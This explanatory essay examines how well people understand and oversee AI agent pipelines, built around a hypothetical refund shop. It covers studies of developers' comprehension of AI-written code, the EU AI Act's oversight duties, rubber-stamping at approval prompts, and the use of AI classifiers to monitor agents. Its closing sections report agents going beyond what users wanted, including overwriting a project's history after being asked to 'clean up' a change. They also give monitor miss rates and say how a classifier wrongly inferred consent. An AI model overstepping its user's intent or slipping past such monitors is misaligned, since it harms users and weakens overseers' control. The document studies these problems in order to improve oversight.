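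The caching bug in Claude Code was in the harness, but someone reading a single session from the end of March 2026 could have found a step where the model had lost its reason for rejecting an obvious fix. By Who&When's definition, that step might well have been the decisive error, since correcting it could have saved the session. The next session left idle for an hour would still have gone wrong in the same way.

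Jarmak therefore asks that an attribution identify the agent, what changed, which action changed it, which later components relied on the result, and what exposed the damage. It should also list the alternatives the reviewer considered. If the evidence can't distinguish between them, she considers "unresolved" the correct verdict, and the record should name the missing observation that would have settled the question.

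In the earlier refund that skipped a customer's past claims, for example, the trace might not show whether the database or the harness had cut the record short. "Unresolved: we did not store the lookup's answer before trimming" would be a better entry than a guess, because the team would know from it what to record before the next failure. A confident guess might lead them to repair a database that works.

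Repeated disagreement can be similarly informative. When reviewers keep disagreeing about whether bad planning or bad retrieval caused the same kind of failure, Jarmak suspects that their categories depend on something the trace doesn't contain.

### Benchmark readers and real operators

Most of the annotators in these studies were students, freelancers or researchers reading logs of systems they did not run. An operator might do better because they know what a complete customer record looks like or what changed last week. But familiarity can also mislead. The engineers who restarted their build servers several times before suspecting the message queue knew their system well, and an outsider might have suspected the queue sooner.

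The annotators also had help that operators often lack. They knew that every run they read had failed, whereas an operator first has to notice the failure. They usually had the task's correct answer or a test result. Zhang and colleagues excluded runs that failed because of the infrastructure, so their annotators didn't have to rule out infrastructure faults, as an operator must.

In other respects, benchmarks are harder than ordinary work. Pan and colleagues found that most deployed agents work in short runs. The automatically assembled teams in Who&When made about ten model calls per run, so the 50% accuracy on those logs is probably a better guide to a refund pipeline than the 24% on runs of 156 steps. An annotator also sees each failure only once, while the shop's team can compare a wrong refund with thousands of correct ones, look for where it differs, and test a suspected cause on the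 next case.

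## How well developers know code that AI wrote for them

If the refund shop traces a wrong payment to its harness, someone has to read and repair the harness code. Builders told Lyu and colleagues that models now write much of this code, faster than people can read it. Those reports don't establish how well developers understand code they requested, checked and accepted but did not write. Researchers can measure this by having people write some code themselves and generate some with AI, then testing how well they understand each.

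### A search for planted errors

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested 35 students, academics and professional developers on three short Java tasks. The tasks were to remove the last line break from a piece of text, turn percentages into grades, and calculate invoices for different kinds of customer. Each required a single method, a named block of code that does one job.

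Every participant wrote one method alone, wrote another with help from a chat model, and only read the description of the third. This crossover design let the researchers compare each person with themselves, so differences in skill mattered less. They told participants the study was about code quality and efficiency, because people who expected a test might have studied their code more closely than usual.

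Participants revised their two methods until both passed the researchers' tests. The researchers then planted four errors in each, such as a count that was off by one or a reversed condition, and participants searched for them without other tools. For the third task, they searched a method they had never seen, which contained five errors.

| Code | Errors found | Time for the search | Adjusted time per error found |
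|---|---|---|---|
| Self-written | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 s |
| Generated with the chat model | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 s |
| Unseen | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 s |

Participants finished the search 20% faster in their own code than in generated code and found 11% more errors. The last column comes from a statistical model that adjusts for participants' skill, task order and differences between tasks. After these adjustments, each error took 21.7% less time to find in self-written code than in generated code (p = 0.043, so a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if there were no real one). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 38%, so the real advantage could be large or hardly noticeable.

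The difference between generated and unseen code is much clearer. Participants needed 52.3% less time per error in generated code than in unseen code (p < 0.001, interval about 40% to 62%). Nine participants said that generated code usually feels like unknown code to them, but on average participants knew it far better than unseen code. Part of this advantage may come from having worked on the problem, which they had not done for the unseen method.

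Participants also wrote methods faster with the chat model, taking 14 minutes 31 seconds on average instead of 24 minutes 41 seconds alone. They later lost only 30 seconds of the ten minutes they gained, so using the model makes sense if only speed matters. But they missed 20% of the errors in generated code, compared with 11.5% in their own. In ten methods with four errors each, that would be eight missed errors instead of about five.

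The search for errors partly tested memory. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59.3% of the errors they found in their own methods and 34.3% of those they found in generated methods. Since everyone did the search in the same session as the programming, the results don't show whether the author's advantage would last several months.

Some participants knew their generated code much less well than others. Oertel and colleagues measured how many lines of the finished method came from the model, and how many words participants copied from the task description into their prompts. Higher values on both measures predicted a slower search, and participants who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task were slower than either effect alone would suggest. The researchers had not planned this analysis, which covers only 35 people, so the result is better treated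 as a hypothesis. Someone who finds a task dull or difficult may copy more and also learn less, without the copying causing them to learn less.

Developers have some sense of how well they know their code. Of the 33 who rated their understanding, 12 (36%) rated it higher for their own code, 18 rated it the same for both and three rated it higher for the generated code. People who gave higher ratings also found errors faster. Yet ten participants admitted that they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one described the process as "tests pass, zap, done." Screen recordings showed no obvious extra checking of generated code.

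### Four experiments with other designs

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied whether programmers still learn an unfamiliar Python library when a chat assistant can write the code for them. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, had students add features to an existing application. Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, also used a code base new to the participants. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had students build a browser game. Half used an agent that edited their files, while the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves.

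| Study | Design | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oertel and colleagues | 35 people; each searched self-written, generated and unseen methods | Time per planted error | 41.6 s in generated code, 32.5 s in self-written |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers learning a library, half with a chat assistant | 27-point quiz on the library | 4.15 points lower with AI |
| Qiao and colleagues | 15 graduate students extending 3,818 lines of code, first without GitHub Copilot, then with it | 15-point test on the code base | 7.27 points with AI, 7.86 without; not significant |
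| Alakmeh and colleagues | 21 people changing an unfamiliar code base, with and without AI | Comprehension and transfer to new tasks | No major difference in comprehension |
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 students, with a coding agent or a limited chatbot | 12 questions about their own code | Substantially lower with the agent |

Much of the disagreement comes from whose code people were tested on. In Qiao and colleagues' study, each new feature needed 70 to 80 lines, about 2% of the application. Participants had written almost none of the rest in either condition, so they had little knowledge from writing it to lose. The same probably applies to Alakmeh and colleagues' code base. Oertel and colleagues and Balepur and colleagues asked people about code they had just produced, so writing it themselves could make a much bigger difference.

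The two studies that found no clear effect were also the smallest. Qiao and colleagues tested 15 people, whose comprehension scores had a standard deviation of about three points, so they could easily have missed a real loss of one point. Their participants always used Copilot second, when they already knew the application, which should have raised their scores. The result is therefore compatible with some harm to comprehension. There is clearer evidence that good work with Copilot did not indicate good understanding. On average, participants passed 7.2 of 13 tests with Copilot and 4.2 without it, but one person who passed all 13 scored only 5 out of 15 on comprehension.

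An average can also hide differences between people who use the same tool. According to Oertel and colleagues' summary of a study by Alakmeh and colleagues, participants who let the AI steer their work did well only while they had access to it, and struggled with comprehension and transfer. Those who stayed in charge evidently had less trouble.

Encountering errors may be part of how people learn. Shen and Tamkin found that the typical participant ran into three errors without AI and one with it, and the groups differed most on quiz questions about debugging. Five of Oertel and colleagues' participants said that their own mistakes had taught them where to look. Learning less with AI doesn't seem to be limited to beginners. More than half of Shen and Tamkin's participants had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic describes them as mostly junior, and average quiz scores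 were lower with AI at every level of experience. The assistant also didn't save a statistically significant amount of time in that study, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

Balepur and colleagues' comparison is the closest to how people now build harnesses, because an agent edited the code. Agent users could review each change before accepting it. The seven who accepted changes one file at a time answered 78% of the questions correctly, against 62% for the six who just sent the next prompt. Both groups scored below the chatbot group's average.

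Students then had to extend their own game without the agent, for instance by adding a reset button. The agent group did slightly better, apparently because they started from more complete games. Among students whose first versions were equally good, the chatbot group did better. Similarly, if a team's AI-written harness is well organised, the first few changes may go smoothly, and the team may wrongly conclude that it understands the code.

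### Comprehension debt in one person and in a team

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines cognitive debt, or comprehension debt, as the accumulated gap between how well a person or team understands software and how well they need to understand it for current or future work. By this definition, people need to understand only what their work requires. The shop's support supervisor doesn't need to know how the harness discards old messages, but an engineer who is about to change that code does.

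Oertel and colleagues measured individual developers' understanding. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) uses "cognitive debt" for a team's loss of shared understanding, and "intent debt" for missing records of a system's goals and reasons. A team can make up for what one member doesn't know. Colleagues who have never read the payment code can ask the developer at the shop who wrote it. But if an agent wrote it and a developer approved it because the tests passed, there may be nobody who holds what Naur called the program's theory, and so nobody to ask.

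Tavantzis and colleagues analysed 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners, published between February 2025 and September 2026 to learn how working engineers describe the problem. The writers describe debt that builds up while the software works, its tests pass and the team keeps releasing features. The team notices the debt only when someone has to change the code or deal with an incident. One writer says a repair that takes ten minutes when someone understands the system can take four hours when nobody does.

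Tests don't reveal the debt because they check only whether code gives the right output for chosen inputs. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, the self-written and generated methods had passed the same tests before the search began, yet participants did not know them equally well. Reviewers could find the gap by asking the author to explain the change. But several practitioners report that reviews have become shallower, so fewer colleagues learn about a change by reviewing it. Engineers also tend to blame messy code when a system is hard to change, and they may rewrite the code when the problem is that they don't know it well enough.

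These accounts explain how debt can go unnoticed, but not how common it is. People who write articles about AI tend to be enthusiasts or sceptics, and some sources came from companies with products to sell. Publication peaked in March 2026, the month after a widely read post by Storey, so the writers may have learned to describe their troubles in similar terms. Storey also co-wrote the study. The researchers left out articles that merely restated her position and deliberately reported no frequencies.

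*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 116 professional developers in Bangladesh about their work with AI. About 93% agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they could not explain afterwards, and 99% had accepted generated code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. A single such occasion would be enough for a yes, so the figures don't measure how much code developers fail to understand.

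One practitioner suggests measuring the debt more directly. A team picks the files that change most often, identifies which ones AI wrote, and checks whether two engineers can explain each one. The shop could do this for its harness in an afternoon, before an incident forces someone to read the code.

### From single methods to a whole harness

A harness is much larger than the methods in Oertel and colleagues' experiment, and several participants expected the gap in understanding to grow with the size of the task. Suppose an agent writes the code that trims long customer records to fit the context window. Every test passes because the test records are short, but months later the pipeline starts ignoring some customers' earlier refunds. A developer who had written the trimming code would probably suspect it quickly, because they would have had to decide what to cut first, while one who had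 only approved it might spend the afternoon examining the database.

The planted errors were also easier to find than many real faults, because each was within a single method. Someone who can find a reversed condition in half a minute may be no better than anyone else at finding a fault that arises between components, as Claude Code's caching bug did.

Oertel and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, a small model by 2026 standards, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. It failed the grading task at the first attempt in all ten trials. Participants had to find out what was wrong, which probably taught them something about the code. A current model would probably get the method right immediately, giving them less reason to read the code. But Oertel and colleagues point out that a stronger model might also write code closer to what the developer expects, which would make it easier to understand.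 Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than chat assistants do, because agents require less of the user. The large gap in the browser-game experiment fits that expectation, although the chatbot there was deliberately restricted.

A more basic objection is that most people in large organisations already work on code somebody else wrote, so they never had an author's knowledge to lose. The experiment partly supports this view. Participants took about 2.7 times as long per error in unseen code as in their own, but only 1.3 times as long in generated code. A developer who prompted for a component is therefore much better prepared to repair it than a colleague who has never seen it.

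But a colleague who inherits a component can usually question the developer responsible for it, who may know it less well if AI generated it. Newcomers may also find generated code harder or easier to read than a colleague's code. The experiment can't show which, because two of the three methods used as unseen code were generated.

Latif and colleagues found that developers' understanding of generated code depended on whether they had written it or whether it followed their team's shared conventions, not on seniority. This suggests that large teams could help colleagues read generated code by making agents follow the house style. Teams usually write these conventions in instruction files that the agent loads automatically, but they rarely check whether the files work. An engineer who relies on the conventions therefore needs to confirm that the agent followed them.

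### Whether AI explanations produce understanding

A developer who doesn't understand generated code can ask a model to explain it. Opus 4.7's success with the caching bug suggests that models can be good at analysing code. If a team can get an accurate explanation whenever it needs one, its members may not have to remember as much about the code.

This works best for questions that can be answered from the code, such as what a function does with an empty list. The code may not show why someone chose a particular limit, and a practitioner in Tavantzis and colleagues' collection warns that AI may then "invent a confident-sounding reason". A team can reduce this risk by saving the prompts and design decisions, so that later explanations can be based on them. The team also has to know which part of the system to ask about. In the Logstash incident, even an excellent explanation of the slow server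 would have kept the engineers looking in the wrong place.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether asking for explanations helps people understand code. In Shen and Tamkin's study, two participants who generated code and then asked questions about it averaged 86% on the quiz, while four who only had the assistant write code averaged 39%. But in Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the six agent users who asked for an explanation of the code averaged 64%, about the same as the 25 who had copied the task's requirements into a prompt. These groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the AI, so the results may differ because more of the people asking questions were curious in the first study and confused in the second.

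Developers evidently need to do more than read what the AI writes to understand the code. Qiao and colleagues divided their participants by comprehension score and found that the lower half spent 24% of their time viewing Copilot's responses, compared with 8% for the upper half. After writing code, the upper half went back to look at it 4.7 times as often as the lower half. Weaker programmers may need to read more, so the comparison doesn't prove that inspecting code causes understanding. But it suggests that a developer should check an explanation against the code, for example by predicting what a small change will do and then running it.

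All of these tests took place soon after the programming, so they don't show whether the understanding lasts. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes longer-lasting gains outside programming. In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked for explanations of concepts, while people who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. In other trials, with 1,222 participants in total, AI help improved immediate performance but reduced later unaided performance, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

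Explanations can therefore produce understanding that lasts at least a week, although participants chose what to ask for in these trials too. Maintaining a harness requires knowledge that lasts for months while the code keeps changing. Researchers could test whether explanations produce such knowledge by randomly assigning some developers to work through explanations of their generated code, then asking all the developers to repair their code a few months later.

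## The legal duty to understand and the practice of approval

The supervisor who approves the shop's refunds has only seconds for each one, while a developer repairing generated code can set aside an afternoon to study it. European law will still require people in positions like the supervisor's to understand some of the AI systems they oversee. Figures from 2026 suggest that many people who have to approve an agent's actions one by one soon stop reading them.

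### The five abilities in Article 14

The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024. Most of the Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which can include software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Under Article 14, the provider, which develops the system, must deliver it in a form that enables the people overseeing it to do five things.

The refund pipeline would probably not be high-risk. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, a system isn't high-risk under the Act's list of uses if its intended purpose matches none of them. The pipeline is still a convenient example of what the duties would involve. The table pairs each ability, as worded on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, with the tests of understanding it draws on.

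| Ability | Related test | What the shop's supervisor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Understand capacities and limitations, and monitor for anomalies | Contents and reach; prediction; diagnosis | Which cases the pipeline gets wrong, how much it can pay, and what a normal day looks like |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | None directly | A reason to keep checking after thousands of correct refunds |
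| Interpret the output correctly | Diagnosis | The knowledge that the reviewer's "pass" means only that the summary, ruling and receipt agree |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Prediction; diagnosis | The order record, and a way to recover money |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Contents and reach | A stop button that accounts for payments in progress |

Even stopping the pipeline safely takes some knowledge. If the supervisor stops it after a payment has gone out but before the harness has recorded the receipt, the restarted pipeline could pay the customer twice. The engineers who build the stop button have to know which steps it can safely interrupt.

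None of the five abilities matches the test of whether someone can change a pipeline without surprises. An overseer could have all five and still not foresee that shortening the refund period would make the policy checker and the reviewer conflict.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that the list also omits a system's input, though it mentions the output. This could be serious for agents, because faults are much harder to find in traces without inputs.

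The same researchers criticise the list for mixing concrete requirements, such as a stop button, with vague ones, such as a proper understanding of limitations. Each ability is also required only "as appropriate and proportionate", so companies and courts will have to decide case by case how much understanding is enough. Article 14 also doesn't oblige anyone to test whether an overseer has understood the system. A provider could argue that a manual and a training course enable understanding, even if the supervisor can't predict how the pipeline will handle a lamp that arrived late.

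### Duties of the organisation that uses the system

Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep any logs they control for at least six months.

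These duties cover some of what Article 14 leaves out, since a supervisor with no time to open the order record arguably lacks the necessary support. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. A chart shows who would be blamed for a wrong refund, but not whether that person could have recognised the error. Similarly, six months of logs won't explain a failure if they contain only times and token counts and nobody stored the messages.

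The shop would probably have both sets of duties. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* explains, a provider can be an organisation that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name. The technical team would therefore have to design the oversight that the supervisor carries out, even though the model and harness come from other companies.

Neither article applies yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, 2026). Both articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

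There is little official guidance on agents. The European Commission has answered a question about them but describes its considerations as preliminary. On 19 May 2026, it published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) describes them as influential but not strictly binding. According to Arthur Cox, the draft requires providers to assess complex and agentic systems as a whole, and human oversight doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class. Assessing the whole system makes sense for pipelines because many of their faults arise between parts.

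### What users do at the approval prompt

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. But an approval prompt is an obvious way to let a person override an agent, and the best data on how people use such prompts come from Claude Code.

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of approval prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had also written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

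Users were much more critical when Claude Code asked them to approve a plan, and rejected 39% of plans. People may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so this figure doesn't measure how many errors they caught. But it suggests that the same people will read and object when a question comes rarely and concerns something they care about. A supervisor might do better if asked one question about an unusual group of refunds than if asked to approve 200 refunds separately.

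People who approve fewer actions aren't necessarily paying less attention. Anthropic found in February that experienced users approved more actions automatically and interrupted more often. It concluded that governments should not require people to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic benefits when customers interrupt its product less, but its position is compatible with Article 14, which only requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

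### Why a high approval rate is ambiguous

A 97% approval rate could mean that users click without reading, or that they read carefully and the agent rarely asks for anything harmful. Suppose a share *b* of requests is harmful, and a reviewer refuses a share *h* of the harmful requests and a share *f* of the safe ones. The overall refusal rate is then

r = bh + (1 − b)f.

Anthropic's figure gives *r* = 3%, which leaves three unknowns in one equation. Each of these invented reviewers approves 970 requests out of 1,000:

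| Reviewer | Harmful requests | Harmful ones refused | Safe ones refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a badly behaved agent | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Inattentive, with the same agent | 30 | 1 | 29 |
| Careful but fussy, with a well-behaved agent | 1 | 1 | 29 |

A low approval rate is no better evidence of good oversight. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes official guidance that treats a decision as fully automated if the person agrees with the algorithm too often. Green objects that people often override algorithms that are right. For example, judges in several parts of the United States frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants before trial, which kept more people in jail. A rule that rewarded disagreement would encourage the shop's supervisor to refuse a few refunds at random.

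Separating attention from habit requires measuring *h* and *f* directly, using requests whose correct answers are known. To measure *h*, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

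This is strong evidence that people in such conditions approve without reading, but weaker evidence about people at work, because the testers had no project of their own to lose. The published results also don't include *f*, the share of safe commands that testers refused, so someone who refused everything would have had a perfect score.

The shop could run a similar test by adding five wrong refunds to the supervisor's queue each day and blocking their payment. After 20 working days it would have 100 results. If the supervisor caught half of them, the standard error would be five percentage points, which is precise enough to tell a careful reviewer from an inattentive one. A second person could recheck a sample of the refusals to estimate how many correct refunds the supervisor had turned down.

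However, planted errors can make supervisors stop trusting the system. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate to keep operators alert for this reason. The shop could reduce this problem by telling supervisors about the tests and running them rarely. It could also check approved refunds afterwards, but if only one in a thousand is wrong, it would need a very large sample to learn how often supervisors miss errors.

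### Bainbridge on monitoring a machine

Bainbridge wrote about chemical plants and aircraft, long before language models existed. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they don't know how to automate. The operator then has to watch for rare faults and take over when one occurs, and automation makes both jobs harder.

People are poor at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. A queue of refunds is busier than a steady dial, but wrong refunds may be as rare as changes on the dial, and the testers' results suggest a similar decline in attention. An alarm can detect these events instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't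 solve this either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Taking over requires skills that operators lose when they stop using them. The shop's first supervisors may have processed refunds by hand for years and know that a mug should not cost $84. Bainbridge feared that automated plants were relying on former manual operators, who had skills that later generations would not have. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

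She called the monitor's task "impossible" when a computer makes decisions because human judgement isn't good enough, since a person then has no good way to decide whether to accept them. The refund pipeline avoids this difficulty because a competent person could judge every step. But its supervisor would still have to contend with boredom, fading skills and a shortage of time.

### Green's case against relying on overseers

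Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and related documents on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that most research contradicts the documents' shared assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. London police judged computer-generated face matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Explaining an algorithm's recommendations is a common remedy, but it can increase people's trust in wrong ones. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

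Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which a judge cannot look up. The refund supervisor can check a price against an order, so the task should be easier. Green also cites a study of child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But research on automation bias includes cases where people followed wrong advice even though they had contradictory evidence available, so access to the order record may not be enough.

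Green also objects that ineffective oversight can be worse than none, because it makes a flawed system seem acceptable and shifts blame to the person with the least control over it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed sloppy investigators. Yet the chief admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. If the refund pipeline overpaid for months, the shop could similarly blame the supervisor who approved the payments, although the technical team chose what the screen displays.

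Green proposes that government agencies justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before starting. A private shop has no equivalent of public approval for its refund system, but it could run the planted-error test before launch. If supervisors caught only 14% of the wrong refunds, the shop would know not to rely on their approval as a safeguard.

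### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz and colleagues are more hopeful and try to define when oversight works. They consider an overseer effective if and only if the overseer has the power to change what happens (causal power), knows enough about the situation (epistemic access), can choose an action and carry it out (self-control), and wants to reduce the risk (fitting intentions).

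The shop's supervisor has causal power because refusing a refund prevents it. Epistemic access is the obvious weakness, because the approval screen shows so little. An exhausting shift could undermine self-control, and a bonus for clearing the queue could change the supervisor's intentions. A stop button helps only with causal power. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), effectiveness similarly depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work.

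Sterz and colleagues hold that someone who meets the first three conditions is also morally responsible for the outcome. If the supervisor could not have known that $84 was wrong, they were not morally responsible for approving it. This makes Green's complaint about blame more precise, although Sterz and colleagues caution that legal responsibility may differ.

Overseers can have epistemic access while being ignorant of much of a system, if they know enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. The definition doesn't specify how much knowledge is enough, and there are at least four views on that.

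### Knowing how the pipeline works

Overseers need to know how a pipeline works to handle failures nobody has seen before. Bainbridge argued that operators can devise a new response only if they have adequate knowledge of the process, and that written procedures cannot cover every possibility. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. A supervisor who knows only the approval procedure would have no reason to suspect that a shortened customer record had caused a string of generous refunds.

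Nobody can fully explain why a model produced a particular ruling, so a requirement to know the whole mechanism would disqualify every overseer. Showing people how a model works can also make them worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes, according to research Green cites.

It is more reasonable to require overseers to know how the parts are connected. The supervisor could learn in a few minutes, for example, that the policy checker and the reviewer both rely on the orchestrator's summary, so their approvals are not two independent checks of the price. The people who diagnose failures need to know much more, including where the harness trims text, but they don't have to be the people who approve refunds. There is therefore a strong case for requiring detailed knowledge of the pipeline somewhere in the organisation, but not for requiring it of every overseer.

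### Knowing what it usually does

Overseers may need to know only how a pipeline usually behaves and where it tends to go wrong. Article 14's phrase "capacities and limitations" fits this kind of knowledge well. Most people rely on the same kind of knowledge when they work with colleagues, whose brains they cannot inspect either. An experienced supervisor will probably question an $84 refund if the screen shows that the order was for a mug.

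Such knowledge can go out of date without warning. After a supplier's update, the pipeline may treat old vouchers differently, but the supervisor will still expect last month's behaviour. A long run of good results also makes people less watchful, which Sterz and colleagues call "learned carelessness". And an automatic system can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, as the record lookup would if it returned an error for an incomplete record.

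The shop can keep supervisors' knowledge current by rerunning a fixed set of cases after every update and telling them what changed. It can also let them practise on known errors, which Sterz and colleagues cite evidence for as a way to help people detect the same errors later. These measures work for failures that someone has seen or imagined. For a new kind of failure, the supervisor needs either a colleague who knows how the pipeline works or a limit on the damage the pipeline can do.

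### Limiting the damage instead

A hard limit that stops the payment tool from sending more than $100 or paying twice for one order protects the shop from larger losses, even if the supervisor has stopped paying attention by the end of a long shift. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. Willison (2026), responding to Anthropic's study, also preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

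Making actions reversible lets people concentrate on the few that aren't. In its February analysis, Anthropic classified only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls as irreversible, so a person with time to read one call in a hundred could in principle read all the irreversible ones. But nearly half of the calls analyzed were for software engineering, where people can often undo a change. In the refund pipeline, at least one step in eight is a payment. The shop could make each payment reversible for 24 hours by delaying it, although customers would have to wait.

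Someone still has to understand the system well enough to set the limits, and Crane's token showed how easily a company can be wrong about what a credential permits. Limits also take work to maintain. Anthropic describes isolated environments as safe but demanding, because each new capability needs its own configuration. Small errors can also add up without any of them exceeding a limit. If the pipeline overpaid 1% of 2,000 daily refunds by $50, every payment could stay within a $100 limit, but the shop would lose $1,000 a day.

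A daily total and regular checks against the order records would reduce that loss. More importantly, an engineer can work out the permissions once, with the documentation open, whereas a supervisor would have to understand every refund within seconds. The engineer also needs less knowledge to establish what the payment tool can do than the supervisor needs to predict what the orchestrator will do. For most of the shop's risks, limits are therefore a better first step than a more attentive supervisor, but they don't help much with deciding whether a particular customer deserved a refund.

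### Leaving the understanding to another AI

Another AI system can review every step without fatigue. In auto mode, a classifier model checks the agent's riskier actions before they run. In Anthropic's study, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and its success rate did not fall in longer sessions. It blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only six that it had allowed. Requiring human approval as well would have raised the total only from 937 to 943.

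On 14 August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. It had also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, and a model graded the harm, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

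Willison agreed that the classifier was better than constant prompts, but said it would still have missed 11% of the dangerous commands. These commands were obviously dangerous. In March, an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly have been between about 9% and 30%.

In most of the earlier version's misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. By design, the classifier saw only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. This kept the agent's arguments and hostile text in files from influencing it, but sometimes left it without the information it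 needed. An AI reviewer for refunds that saw only the orchestrator's summary would have the same problem, however capable it was.

Bainbridge's question about who notices a failed alarm also applies to an AI reviewer, which is another component whose limits the company needs to know. Article 14 requires that natural persons be able to oversee a high-risk system, so an AI reviewer could support but not legally replace the shop's supervisor.

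A reviewer is easier to test than the pipeline it watches, however, because it answers a narrow yes-or-no question. The shop could give it 500 wrong refunds and 500 correct ones, count its mistakes, and repeat the test after each update. A person who knows how often it errs, and on which kinds of refund, can decide where to rely on it. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. If the reviewer handles the routine cases, the supervisor might have eight minutes for a doubtful refund, enough to open the order record and look up the price of the mug.
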